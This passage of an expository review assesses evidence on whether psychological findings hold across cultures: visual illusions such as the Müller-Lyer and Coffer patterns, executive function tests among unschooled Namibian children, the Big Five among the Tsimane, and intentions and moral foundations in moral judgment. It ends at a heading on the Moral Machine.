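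Segall and colleagues had cited Rivers as support, so Amir and Firestone ran modern statistics on his summary tables. Only five of 15 comparisons between groups were significant, and most of those were between groups tested with different versions of the instrument. The Urali and Sholaga showed a clearly larger illusion than the Toda, but neither of these two samples differed significantly from the English participants who used the same instrument. Rivers's Indian results therefore give little support to the carpentry account, and they do not establish the reverse pattern either.

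Later studies also disagree. Comparisons among the Inuit of Baffin Island and the Temne of Sierra Leone supported a link with carpentry, as did several in Zambia and Ghana. But in South Africa, rural Xhosa were more susceptible than urban Xhosa and did not differ from white South Africans. Studies in Australia, Singapore, Canada and the Congo also had mixed or contrary results.

The results of the 1966 study do not fit its explanation very well. For the study, a fieldworker at each site filled in a questionnaire about the landscape, buildings and tools. Amir and Firestone later compared these descriptions with the results, some of which appear below.

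| Sample | People | Surroundings | Illusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| San, southern Africa | 46 | Simple curved windbreaks | Among the three weakest |
| Bété, Ivory Coast | 95 | Rectangular houses, doors and windows | Among the three weakest |
| Mine labourers, South Africa | 72 | A gold mine; some from areas with rectangular houses | Among the three weakest |
| Ijaw, Niger Delta | 162 | Almost perfectly rectangular houses | Below average |
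| Zulu, South Africa | 100 | Mostly round huts, up to a quarter of houses rectangular | Slightly above average |
| Residents of Evanston, Illinois | 208 | Modern American town | Strong |

Of the African samples in the table, only the San fit the carpentry account. Segall and colleagues called the miners' result surprising and openly discussed such inconsistencies, though later writers rarely mention this discussion. They also acknowledged that the age trends did not support their account. If people learn the illusion, it should grow stronger during childhood, but children show it more strongly than adults. Segall and colleagues replied that a proper test would need younger children than anyone had yet studied.

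Amir and Firestone also question how the researchers collected the answers. Many fieldworkers relied on interpreters and were not sure what the participants had heard. One admitted that, after 10 or 20 people, he expected certain answers and felt the urge to make participants reconsider when they gave different ones. The questionnaire on surroundings did not clearly define carpentry and relied heavily on a single observer at each site.

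Their most serious charge concerns the participants the 1966 team excluded. The team left out people whose answers suggested confusion, such as those who always chose the same side. In some samples they removed more than half. They also removed anyone who chose the forked line every time, reasoning that a person who understood the task should waver when the true lengths were close. This rule is hard to defend, because a person who experienced a very strong illusion would also choose the forked line every time. With everybody included, the Zulu came closer to the Western samples.

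The charge is weakened by the fact that Segall and colleagues also analysed all 1,878 sets of answers, and described the results with and without the exclusions as "substantially identical". Both claims can be true, because the general gap between Western and non-Western samples may survive when everyone is included, even if a particular group such as the Zulu moves up the list. The exclusions do not account for the gap, but they make it unwise to rely on the exact position of any one population, or on the figure of zero for the San.

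Amir and Firestone suggest that uneven translation, biased testing and the exclusions could together produce a strong illusion in the West and irregular results elsewhere. This would explain the out-of-place results for the miners and Bété. It explains less well why many of the same non-Western samples scored higher than Westerners on the horizontal-vertical illusion.

Some newer evidence suggests that the illusion's strength can vary. *Cultural and relational factors in interpersonal distance regulation* compared people in Spain, Italy and Japan, and found the Spaniards more susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion and the Japanese less so. Right angles are common in all three countries, so carpentry is an unlikely cause. In *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions*, people with trained visual expertise judged the figure correctly 96% of the time when the lines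 differed clearly in length, compared with 87% for others. The two groups did equally well when the lengths were close. Differences like these are much smaller than the one between a population that sees the illusion and one that cannot.

The illusion probably does vary somewhat, but nobody has shown reliably by how much, or why. Psychologists were right to ask whether findings from American students held elsewhere, but many then accepted that this one did not on evidence they would have criticized in any other study: a sample of 46 foragers, questions put through interpreters, and a theory that wrongly predicted where several of its own samples would fall. A claim that a finding is not universal needs as much scrutiny as a claim that it is, because researchers and textbook writers find a surprising exception at least as attractive as a general law.

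Later accounts added errors. Gregory wrote in 1965 that the Zulu do not experience the illusion, and a later popular account claimed that Zulu villages contain no objects with sharp angles, although the fieldworkers had recorded rectangular houses there and the Zulu are well known for their spears. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding*, a 2026 article that warns researchers against overgeneralizing, still repeats the older version of the San result, describing the effect as "nonexistent" among San foragers.

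### Whether people see other figures differently

The most direct challenge to Amir and Firestone comes from a study of drawings other than the Müller-Lyer illusion. In *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) compared people in Britain and the United States with people in a Namibian town and in rural Namibian villages. They report profound differences and conclude that culture shapes vision more than Amir and Firestone allow.

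Their best-known result uses the Coffer illusion, a black-and-white pattern that looks to most Western readers like rows of rectangular panels. It also contains 16 circles, in the gaps between the rectangles. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports that 97% of British and American participants saw only rectangles, or rectangles first. Among the Himba, who herd livestock in northern Namibia, 96% of participants from traditional villages saw only circles, or circles first. The villages consist of round huts built around a livestock enclosure.

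The study covered six figures. According to a Russian news report, Rambler's *Найдена причина устойчивости африканцев к зрительным иллюзиям*, villagers differed radically from Westerners on four of them, and the townspeople fell in between. In one figure, the café wall, parallel lines appear to slope because the tiles between them are staggered. In another, wavy lines appear to zigzag. Most villagers saw the parallel lines as parallel and the wavy ones as wavy.

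These results are hard to dismiss as small differences in degree, but they do not show that the old account of the Müller-Lyer illusion is right. The Coffer pattern can correctly be seen as either rectangles or circles, so seeing circles first is not a mistake. People may differ in what they attend to or expect, while the earlier stages of their vision work in the same way. But about half the villagers could not find the rectangles even after a hint, which suggests a more lasting difference than a momentary choice of where to look. The café wall and the wavy lines are more relevant because they concern whether a line looks distorted.

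Amir and Firestone's questions about the 1966 study also apply to the methods here. British and American participants answered online, while Kroupin tested people in Namibia in person. This could explain part of the gap between the countries, but not why Namibian townspeople differed from Namibian villagers. Towns and villages also differ in many ways besides the shape of their buildings. Jules Davidoff, a psychologist who has long worked with the Himba, called the Coffer result sensational but noted that the study does not directly reveal the mechanisms behind the illusions.

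The work is also at an early stage of publication. *Beyond Muller-Lyer* is an abstract in the proceedings of a 2025 conference. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* described the Coffer study as a preprint that other researchers had not yet reviewed, and it was still a preprint in April 2026. A longer version, *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception*, is fairly cautious in its abstract, which calls the division between universal and cultural perception "a wide-open area of research".

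Earlier research with the Himba used the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller when surrounded by large circles and larger when surrounded by small ones. Bremner, Doherty and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Culture and the Urban Environment*, tested 336 people in Britain and Namibia. British children showed a robust illusion from the age of 7 or 8. Children in traditional Himba villages showed none until 9 or 10, and the illusion remained weaker among villagers into adulthood. Himba children who grew up in the nearest town were more susceptible than those in the villages. The Müller-Lyer literature has no evidence this good that surroundings affect the strength of an illusion, though here too the villagers eventually see it.

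The contrast does not extend to every pair of countries. Scientific American reports that Michael Frank of Stanford University and his team found no strong difference in the Ebbinghaus illusion between people in the United States and China. But when the team asked participants to describe a picture, Chinese participants said more about the background and Americans said more about the objects in front. Frank notes that the tasks on which the two countries differed tended to involve language and slow, deliberate reasoning.

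The cause of the Himba results is still unclear. One study found that villagers who had visited the local town even once showed a stronger Ebbinghaus illusion than those who had never been. The visit itself may not have caused the difference, because villagers went for their own reasons, including their health, and were not assigned to go by the researchers. Those who had gone many times also showed no stronger illusion than those who had gone once.

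## Executive function and the Big Five: tests that measure different things in different societies

Psychologists can't measure memory, self-control or personality directly, so they infer them from test scores. A test may work in the society where psychologists built it but measure something else, or nothing coherent, in another. A universal claim about one of these traits can therefore fail because of the test. This problem hardly arises with visual illusions, where an experimenter can check with a ruler whether two lines are equal.

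A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in every group. Two people with equal ability should then get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to. Suppose psychologists test memory in two towns by asking children to repeat strings of digits. The children's memories are equally good, but schools in one town drill their pupils in reciting digits, which adds two digits to every pupil's score. The psychologists wrongly conclude that the children in that town have better memories.

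The test still ranks the children correctly within each town. In the usual statistical model, a person's expected score is *a* + *b* × ability, where *a* is a starting point and *b* is how steeply the score rises with ability. In the example, *b* is the same in both towns but *a* is two digits higher in one. The weakest requirement, configural invariance, is that the same questions belong together in every group. Metric invariance also requires an equal *b*. Scalar invariance, which is needed to compare the towns' averages, requires an equal *a* as well. If the drill helped only the pupils who attend regularly, a high score would partly reflect attendance, and even the ranking within that town would be misleading.

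### Executive function in and out of school

Executive function is the set of abilities people use to control their thoughts and actions, such as keeping information in mind, holding back a habitual response and switching from one rule to another. Tests of these abilities appear in national assessments of children, and in 2019 Obradović and her colleagues described executive function as a "culturally universal index of early development".

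Nearly all the evidence comes from children in industrialized countries where everyone goes to school. A review found only 26 studies that compared executive function across cultures. In 23 of them, every sample came from such countries, and the other three tested populations with at least some schooling.

Reasons for doubt date back to the 1960s, when John Gay and Michael Cole gave unschooled Kpelle farmers in Liberia a few cards showing shapes that differed in form, colour and number. They asked the farmers to sort the cards one way, then a second way, then a third. All of them managed the first sort, but even with unlimited time and repeated explanations, 35% did not make a second and 84% did not make a third. Children in industrialized countries usually pass a nearly identical test by age five.

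Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The cultural construction of "executive function"*, tested 283 children in four groups. The British children were visitors to a university open event in Nottingham. The Tsimane children in Bolivia went to school, but often shared no language with their teachers. The other two groups came from closely related peoples (the Himba, Twa and Zemba) in the Kunene region on the border of Namibia and Angola. One group attended good schools and the other had never been to school.

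The children did five common tasks. In card sorting, they sorted cards by one feature, such as colour, then had to switch to another, such as shape. In the hand game, they copied the experimenter's fist or open palm 15 times, then had to make the opposite gesture 15 times. They repeated lists of unrelated common nouns, first in the same order (forward span) and later in reverse (backward span). Psychologists often use digits for these span tests. Finally, the children had two minutes to name as many members of a category, such as animals, as they could.

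| | UK | Tsimane | Kunene, in school | Kunene, no school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 76 | 73 | 70 | 64 |
| Ages (average) | 3–15 (7.7) | 5–17 (10.6) | 6–18 (11.7) | 5–17 (9.7) |
| Over 10 and did not switch in card sorting | None | 6 of 31 | 1 of 41 | 7 of 20 |
| Hand game, opposite gestures out of 15† | – | 1.8 fewer | 1.6 fewer | 3.1 fewer |
| Repeated at least two words in reverse | 100% | 50% | 91% | 22%* |
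| Words named in two minutes† | – | 15 fewer | 13 fewer | 15 fewer |

†*Compared with the British children, after allowing for age and sex.*

*The article's results give 22% as the share who failed, but its discussion says a large majority of children without good schooling failed, so 22% is probably the share who succeeded.

The British children were the youngest on average, yet 27 of the 76 repeated more than four words in forward span, compared with 7 of the 207 children in the other groups. Four items is roughly what people can hold in mind without a strategy such as silently repeating the list. Kroupin and colleagues suggest that children may learn such strategies only in certain surroundings, such as schools.

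They also write that unschooled Kunene children were 61.4 times less likely than British children to switch in card sorting. That figure is an odds ratio, and it makes the gap sound wider than it is, since 13 of the 20 unschooled children older than 10 did switch.

The comparison within Kunene is the most informative because the two groups share a region and a way of life. The schooled children did better at card sorting, the hand game and backward span. In forward span and word naming, the difference between the Kunene groups was too small to be sure of, but British children scored far higher than both. School attendance alone doesn't explain every gap. Children in Britain also grow up with schooled parents, and they may know more names for animals, as Kroupin and colleagues acknowledge.

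The researchers did not assign children to schools, and families who send their children to school may differ from those who do not, so the article says that the results are consistent with an effect of schooling but do not prove one. Joseph Henrich, a co-author, was less cautious in the Harvard Gazette's *Taking a second look at executive function*, where he said the pattern suggests that "it's really about schooling".

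Kroupin and colleagues considered whether poor nutrition, stress or genes could have held back the unschooled children's development. If card sorting measured only brain maturity, about a third of the unschooled children over 10 would be behind British five-year-olds. Yet children of that age in rural Kunene look after livestock and younger siblings, jobs no one in Britain would give a five-year-old. In an earlier experiment with a less arbitrary test of flexible thinking, Himba adults, most of them unschooled, did better than schooled Westerners.

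The article concludes that the standard tasks measure both capacities that all people have and skills that only some societies teach. Changing the materials would not stop the tasks from measuring those taught skills. Kroupin and colleagues imagine a Himba psychologist who considers herding a basic mental skill and finds that children in Boston cannot guide a few goats through a day of grazing. The Boston children would do better if she turned her test into a video game, but it would still measure a skill of little use in Boston.

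### Whether the tasks failed

Mazzaferro, Obradović and colleagues (2026), in *The case for contextually grounded executive function measurement*, objected that psychologists already knew this. In their view, Western tasks do not validly measure executive function elsewhere, so the article only adds to the evidence that "contextually misaligned tasks fail to capture how children engage EFs". A child who keeps sorting by colour may be able to switch but see no reason to. *Adaptive habits*, which another critic wrote with four colleagues, similarly distinguishes the capacity for control from the decision to use it. Richland and Zhao (2023), in *Measuring the building blocks of everyday cognition*, had traced the problem to the design of the tasks. By removing everyday context to make the measures purer, psychologists added a hidden requirement that children follow abstract rules with no practical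 purpose.

This objection is reasonable, but it can protect a universal claim from contrary evidence. Obradović's team, which called executive function a universal index, found that many children in a poorer country did not switch in card sorting. The team concluded that these children had not understood the task and left card sorting out of the main analyses. If researchers discard a test wherever children respond unexpectedly, the remaining results will look more alike than they should. Kroupin and colleagues tried to rule out misunderstanding by requiring every child to pass an easier version first. At least 90% of each group passed in card sorting, and every child passed in the hand game.

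Niebaum (2026), in *Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts*, reanalyzed the data to test whether scores are meaningful within each group. Scores rose with age on all five tasks among the unschooled Kunene children, so whatever the tasks measure develops to some extent without school. Among the Tsimane and the schooled Kunene children, higher scorers also tended to do better at mathematics and reading. Niebaum reports that 17 of the 18 such relationships he tested remained positive after he allowed for years of schooling.

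That count slightly overstates the result. Before Niebaum controlled for years of schooling, 17 of the 18 relationships were statistically significant, but afterwards only six were, and two of the positive ones rounded to zero. Children with equal years of schooling may also have learned very different amounts, and those who learned more could be better at both arithmetic and arbitrary card games. Niebaum accepts that features of schooling other than its length may explain the link.

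His analysis is compatible with the original finding because, as the digit drill illustrates, a test may rank children usefully within one population even when its averages cannot be compared with those of another.

Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum*, welcomed the reanalysis and accepted that "executive function" can include both a universal capacity and a set of skills particular to a culture. Their original article had asked psychologists to choose between the two meanings. But they rejected the demand that every task suit what a child already finds familiar. A Himba girl who herds goats this year may start school next year, and a test of school-like demands would then give her teachers useful information, even if she finds it strange. They propose choosing tasks whose demands overlap with those of the places where a child lives or is likely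 to live.

No one in this exchange takes the low scores as evidence that unschooled children have poor self-control. They disagree about whether the tasks failed as a measure or successfully measured something narrower. Either way, researchers can't treat British or American results on these tasks as the normal timetable of human development. They could instead ask adults about behaviour they see every day. *Executive Function from Observation and Reflection Tool (EFFORT)* offers an adaptable set of such questions, which researchers tried out in seven countries.

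### Five factors or two

Psychologists commonly describe personality by five broad traits, the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. They arrived at five traits through factor analysis. People first rate how well many short descriptions fit them. People who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves outgoing, so these two ratings rise and fall together. Factor analysis is used to find a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that could produce these patterns, and to calculate how closely each rating follows each factor. The calculation uses only the numbers, so a researcher then reads the descriptions that go with each factor and names it.

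Researchers have found the Big Five personality factors in more than 50 societies, and some of them call the structure a biologically based human universal. But most of the participants were literate city-dwellers, often students. In one of the largest studies, all five South American samples consisted of college students, and six of the seven African samples answered in English.

Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues (2013), in *How Universal Is the Big Five?*, ran the first test of the Big Five in a largely illiterate indigenous society, among Tsimane adults in Bolivia. They translated a standard questionnaire of 44 descriptions with two bilingual Tsimane assistants, and another translator checked it by translating it back into Spanish. Tsimane has no word for art, so they translated "few artistic interests" as not liking to play music, sing, tell stories or draw. They dropped "has an active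 imagination" because they could not convey it. An assistant read the descriptions aloud to 632 people in 28 villages, who had 1.2 years of schooling on average. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 5, with drawings that showed more of a person's body as the numbers rose.

If the five traits exist in a population, answers to questions about the same trait should agree with one another. Psychologists measure this agreement with Cronbach's alpha and usually want a value of at least 0.70. Among the Tsimane it was 0.69 for conscientiousness, 0.63 for extraversion, 0.58 for agreeableness, 0.54 for openness and only 0.31 for neuroticism. An exploratory factor analysis of the answers did not reproduce the five traits. Only two of the resulting factors were coherent, and the researchers named them prosociality (alpha 0.88) and industriousness (0.83).

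The two factors found among the Tsimane, prosociality and industriousness, overlap with the Big Five. According to Live Science's *'Universal' Personality Traits Are Not, Study Finds*, prosociality mixes items from extraversion and agreeableness, while industriousness draws on the efficiency, perseverance and thoroughness in conscientiousness. *Personality traits across countries* likens the two factors to agreeableness and conscientiousness. An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science therefore overstates the difference when it says that neither factor resembles any of the Big Five. The Tsimane results still contradict the claim that people everywhere vary along the same five separate dimensions.

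Gurven and colleagues also looked for the five factors in other ways. They asked 430 people to rate their spouses, but the answers to questions about the same trait were even less consistent, with an alpha of 0.07 for neuroticism. The five-factor model fitted people who had been to school or spoke Spanish no better than the others, although they might have been more used to such questions.

They also considered acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. Suppose a woman answers 4 both to "is talkative" and to "is reserved". The two answers contradict each other and average 4, one point above the middle of the scale. The correction subtracts this point from all her answers, which leaves her with 3 on both descriptions. The average excess among the Tsimane was only 0.23 points, about the same as the 0.25 that other researchers found among Germans with little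 education. The five factors still did not appear after the correction.

Sixteen of the descriptions are reverse-scored, so agreeing with them lowers a person's score on the trait. When the team removed these, the figures for extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness all rose above 0.70, though the five-factor model as a whole still fitted poorly. The wording of the questionnaire therefore accounts for part of the poor results.

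The interviewer also rated how shy each person seemed, and these ratings correlated with all five traits. People he found shy scored lower on extraversion, as expected, but almost as much lower on openness and agreeableness. Shyness may really be related to these traits among the Tsimane. Or people who felt at ease with him may have described themselves more favourably on everything, which would by itself create one large factor.

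A study of a second society found a similar result, with the same uncertainty. Bailey, Walker and colleagues (2013), in *Heritability and Fitness Correlates of Personality in the Ache*, collected self-reports from 110 of the Aché of Paraguay, and the answers did not support the five factors. But for three of the five traits, the self-reports also did not correlate with other people's descriptions of the same person, so the questionnaire may not have measured much at all.

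Gurven and colleagues suspected that features common to small-scale societies explain the Tsimane structure, if it is real, and Lukaszewski and colleagues pursued the idea in 2017. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's account of their work, the five-factor model fits a population better when people can choose among more occupations and social roles. A quiet, careful person can become a librarian and a bold, sociable one a politician, so different combinations of traits can succeed. Where nearly everyone farms, hunts and raises children, the same few qualities may serve everyone, and traits that vary independently in a city may occur together.

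This explanation is attractive because it predicts where the model should fail. But countries with many occupations also tend to have more schools and more people who are used to questionnaires. It is therefore hard to tell whether the model's fit is related to the variety of roles or to people's skill at answering questionnaires.

### Interviews in poorer countries

In *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations*, Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2019) prefer an explanation close to skill at answering. They analysed 29 face-to-face surveys of 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries, most of which used the same 15 descriptions, three for each trait. They compared the factors with those from an American sample, using a measure of similarity on which 1 is a perfect match and about 0.85 is fair. The surveys averaged 0.73, and the Philippines scored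 lowest, at 0.59. All 15 descriptions fell under the intended traits in only two of 23 datasets.

The team also had answers from 198,356 people in 14 of the same countries who had filled in the questionnaire online. The average similarity was 0.90, and in 10 of the 14 countries all 15 descriptions grouped with the others meant to measure the same trait. Laajaj and colleagues infer that culture is unlikely to be the main cause of the poor results, and point instead to low education, habits of answering and the influence of interviewers. They had already corrected the answers for acquiescence, which reduced the number of cases in which a description was negatively correlated with others meant to measure the same trait from 17 to one.

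However, the website's visitors were young, highly educated and interested enough in their own personalities to take a test for fun. They answered in English, Spanish, German or Dutch. They resembled the students on whom psychologists had established the Big Five, and they differed from the survey respondents in many ways besides answering without an interviewer. The comparison shows that the five factors are not confined to Western countries, but it does not show that a Kenyan farmer has the same personality structure as a Kenyan student and that poor data merely obscured it.

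Conscientiousness predicts earnings in American research, but it did not significantly predict income in 10 of 14 countries in the World Bank's surveys. The survey questions may have failed to identify the organized people, which could lead an economist to conclude wrongly that being organized does not raise income in poor countries.

### Telling a real difference from a faulty test

A statistical check of invariance can show that a test works differently in two groups, but not why. To find out, researchers can keep the same people and change the test. Unschooled adults often do badly on syllogisms because they answer from what they know of the world and not from the premises. They do much better when an experimenter sets the problem in an imaginary world, so the original test exaggerated the difference in reasoning. On backward span, by contrast, many children still could not reverse even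 two words after as many as four explanations with examples, which suggests that they lacked a practised skill. Baumard and Sperber similarly propose changing economic games by giving players in different societies the same full story about the money.

Scores should also agree with evidence from outside the test. Henrich notes that people in Kunene can look over a herd and name the cows and their owners. Anyone who inferred from their recall of word lists that they have poor memories would have to explain this ability. Scores on the Tsimane questionnaire partly agreed with outside evidence, since people who scored high on extraversion smiled more during the interview. The scores were only moderately stable, though. Among 34 people who answered again about a year later, the correlation between the two occasions averaged 0.43.

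Personality researchers can also start from the words that people in a society use to describe one another. The Tsimane, for example, speak of jokers, braggarts, lazy people and people who are easily annoyed. Studies based on local words do not always agree with translated questionnaires. In Italy, translated questionnaires produced a neuroticism factor, but studies built from Italian words did not. In China, researchers found a factor for tradition outside the Big Five. Defenders of the Big Five reply that a language may lack adjectives for some real traits. A locally built test may therefore miss traits too, but a structure that appears with both methods is much harder to attribute to translation.

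Researchers could separate Laajaj's explanation from Gurven's by varying the interview within one population. They could randomly assign people to a live interviewer or a recording, or to plainer wording, and see whether the five factors emerge. If all five emerged, the two Tsimane factors would look like a product of the method. If two factors kept appearing, including in spouses' reports, a real difference in personality structure would become the better explanation.

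For now, the evidence supports some comparisons and not others. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* calls the five factors a "near universal", which is defensible for the literate populations that psychologists have mostly studied. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, reports metric invariance across 31 countries for every trait except neuroticism. Metric invariance lets researchers ask whether conscientious people earn more in each of those countries, but it does not let them rank the countries by conscientiousness. Nor would it let them rank a language model against people who took the same questionnaire. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* describes a comparison of Americans and Filipinos in which almost 40% of the questions worked differently in the two countries,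 even though everyone answered in English.

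## Moral judgment: intentions, moral foundations and the Moral Machine

The 2010 review left out personal values because psychologists already expected them to vary. Psychologists were more willing to generalize about how people make moral judgments, and many held that people everywhere judge a harm largely by whether it was intentional.

Much evidence supported them. Americans judge a failed attempt to harm someone more harshly than an accident that does real harm. A brain region that responds to other people's beliefs also responds differently to deliberate and accidental harms. Even eight-month-old infants take account of what a puppet was trying to do. But researchers had gathered most of this evidence in Western industrialized countries, and none in small-scale societies outside the West.

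### Deliberate and accidental harm

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested the claim with 322 people in ten societies. Two of the societies, Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa in rural Ukraine, were Western. The others were the Hadza, the Himba, the Tsimane, the Sursurunga, the Shuar of Ecuador, the Martu of Australia, the Karo Batak of Indonesia and the villagers of Yasawa in Fiji.

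Each participant heard four short stories in which someone hits another person, takes someone else's bag, poisons the village well or eats a forbidden food. The researchers varied the reason for the act, so a man might steal the bag or mistake it for his own. Other versions left out the intention and gave the character a motive either for or against the act. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and what others would think of the person, each on a five-point scale. Deliberate acts and acts the character had a motive for had similar effects on the ratings, so the researchers combined them as "high intent" and compared them with the other versions.

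Across the ten societies, high intent multiplied the odds of a judgment one point harsher by about 5, which would turn even odds into 5 to 1, or an 83% chance. The factor was 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only 1.5 for the food taboo, which is too small to be sure that intent mattered there.

Intention mattered most in the two Western samples and made no significant difference overall in Yasawa or among the Himba. In *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, Curtin, Barrett and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the data and reported how much more severely people judged high-intent acts than low-intent acts in four of the societies: 1.80 standard deviations in Storozhnitsa, 1.35 in Los Angeles, 0.85 among the Sursurunga and 0.08 in Yasawa.

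The 2016 results imply that most societies share this tendency, but its strength differs a lot. High intent would still multiply the odds by roughly 3 in a society one standard deviation below the average, and by roughly 8 in a society one standard deviation above it.

In a second set of stories, a man hits somebody for a reason that might excuse him.

| Why he hit the other person | How far the reason excused him |
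|---|---|
| The other person was attacking him | Strongly in virtually all societies; people in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa even approved |
| He needed to reach a bucket to put out a fire | Strongly in virtually all societies; people in Storozhnitsa even approved |
| He wrongly thought he was stopping a fight | Strongly in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, not at all in Yasawa |
| He had a history of mental illness | Strongly in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, not at all in Yasawa |
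| He believed that hitting weak people toughens them | Nowhere |

The societies in the study agreed most clearly about self-defence and the fire. The odds of a harsher judgment were 25 times higher for the other stories than for these two. The study has no answers from the Himba for these stories, so the agreement covers nine societies.

Barrett and colleagues reject a strong version of the claim, in which reasons for acting play much the same part in moral judgment everywhere. They accept a weaker version, in which people in every society consider such reasons when judging some acts.

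Customs in parts of the Pacific discourage speculation about what goes on in other people's minds, so the low figure for Yasawa does not mean that people there cannot think about intentions. Curtin and colleagues describe a later experiment in which indigenous Fijians gave intentions more weight after researchers prompted them to think about thoughts.

### Kinship as an explanation

Curtin and colleagues try to explain the differences by kinship intensity, the extent to which kin-based institutions such as clans, cousin marriage and family-owned land organize people's lives. One reason they suggest is that people who live among relatives who watch and depend on one another can predict behaviour from those ties, so guessing at motives adds little. Another is that considering intentions can prolong a feud. If a man from one clan kills a man from another, his own clan will call it an accident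 and the other clan will call it murder. A rule that considers only the death gives them less to argue about.

To measure kinship intensity, the team asked an ethnographer from each of the ten sites about local marriage, residence, descent and land ownership. Three coders then scored nine practices from 0 to 1, and the team averaged the scores. Neither the ethnographers nor the coders knew the hypothesis. Where kinship was more intensive, intention made less difference to judgments of theft, hitting and poisoning. The result for the food taboo was unclear.

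People judged deliberate hitting about equally harshly whatever their kinship system. They judged accidental hitting more harshly where kinship was more intensive, by about a third of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of kinship intensity. This trend narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The societies therefore seem to differ more in how much they excuse accidents than in how harshly they judge deliberate hitting.

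The explanation is plausible but rests on only ten societies, however many people answered in each. The team also registered its hypothesis after some preliminary analysis. Curtin and colleagues say that people in Yasawa and the Sursurunga, who have the most intensive kinship in the sample, attend less to intention than the Himba do. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that intention made no significant difference overall among the Himba, or with the fairly large gap of 0.85 among the Sursurunga.

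The same article reports a search of older ethnographies for strict liability, the practice of holding people responsible for a harm whether or not they intended it. Among the Suku of Congo, for example, even an accidental killing required a payment of two slaves. The ethnographies had enough information to classify only 38 of 146 societies. Sixteen of these clearly had strict liability, ten had something intermediate and twelve did not have it. Societies with more intensive kinship were somewhat more likely to have strict liability, but the link was far from statistically significant.

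### Whether societies can be ranked

The 2016 study had critics from the start. Dan Sperber, who had earlier questioned the economic games, argued in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (Cognition and Culture) that its theory and methods had serious weaknesses. H. Clark Barrett, who had led the study, and Rebecca Saxe, whose brain-imaging research had supported the original claim, offered a more detailed challenge. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021), they argue that researchers should not rank whole societies by how much they care about intentions.

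In their view, people everywhere consider intentions in some situations and ignore them in others. Americans, who seem to care a lot about intentions, think a driver can break a speed limit without meaning to, and they hold a company liable for an accident that nobody in it could have foreseen. Curtin and colleagues classify societies by how they treat killings, but many of these societies distinguish accidents from deliberate harm in other matters.

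Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that Malagasy people expect incest to bring catastrophe on the community even if the couple did not know they were related. According to Barrett and Saxe, the same adults clearly distinguish breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident, which calls for an apology and compensation, from breaking it on purpose, which leads to a village assembly and a further penalty. Asking only about incest would have given a misleading picture of Malagasy morality.

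People who agree that intentions matter may also disagree about how careful someone should have been. For example, those who depend on scarce water may think it reckless to put any unfamiliar substance in a well. The purpose of a judgment matters too. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) argues that people need stronger evidence of someone's intentions to blame than to praise, because blame harms its target and may provoke retaliation.

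Barrett and Saxe also cite the 2016 statistics, but they draw too strong a conclusion from them. They note that the interaction between society and type of offence accounted for about twice as much variance as the interaction between society and intention (0.64 against 0.26). But the larger figure measures how much societies differ in how harshly they judge particular offences, such as theft or a broken taboo, whatever the intention. The effect of intention itself varied about as much between offences (0.25) as between societies (0.26). A ranking of societies therefore captures some real variation but leaves out at least as much.

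### A list of moral foundations

Moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others, proposes that evolution prepared people to care about a few kinds of moral concern, called foundations. There were originally five: care for others, fairness, loyalty to the group, respect for authority, and purity. The theory holds that these foundations are universal, but it predicts that values will vary because societies and political groups differ in how much weight they give to each. Researchers usually measure the foundations with a questionnaire that asks people how relevant certain considerations are to right and wrong, and how much they agree with certain moral statements.

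Atari, Graham and Dehghani (2020), in *Foundations of morality in Iran*, first evaluated this questionnaire among Iranians. They then built a second model of moral values, starting from what mattered to Iranians. They found a further dimension, which they called *qeirat*, a Persian word that roughly means honour, and in particular a readiness to protect one's family. This dimension did not emerge in an American sample.

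A questionnaire built from a list is poorly suited to finding what the list omits. Without a question about *qeirat*, for example, no analysis of the answers can reveal it, however many countries take part. The Iranian study thus shows that a Western list can be incomplete even if all its items matter in Iran.

Americans may also care about protecting their families but think of it as part of loyalty or care, while Iranians connect it with honour in a way that makes it a separate dimension. The comparison does not show that the original foundations are peculiar to the West. With only two countries, it also cannot establish whether *qeirat* is specific to Iran or common to many societies with strong ideas of family honour.

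The number of moral dimensions also depends on the theory a researcher starts with. A rival theory, morality as cooperation, divides morality into seven domains, including family, group and heroism. *Morality-as-Cooperation Theory in Iran* tests a Persian questionnaire based on those seven domains. Some of what Atari and colleagues call *qeirat* might fit under family, group and heroism without needing a new domain.

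Haidt, Graham and their colleagues have since revised their list. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023) splits fairness into equality and proportionality, which makes six foundations, and tests new questions in 25 populations. Its first author, Mohammad Atari, told PsyPost that people's endorsement of moral values varies across cultures and that the nature of morality might vary too (*Decoding morality across cultures*, 2024). The study used seven languages, but its participants had enough education to complete an online survey, so it provides little evidence about people like the Tsimane or the Himba.

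It is harder to state how much cultures have in common for moral foundations than for intentions. Researchers can use the six foundations to describe moral concerns in many countries, but the work in Iran adds at least one dimension that the American list lacked. Counting categories also does not measure what share of anyone's moral thinking the list covers.

### The Moral Machine

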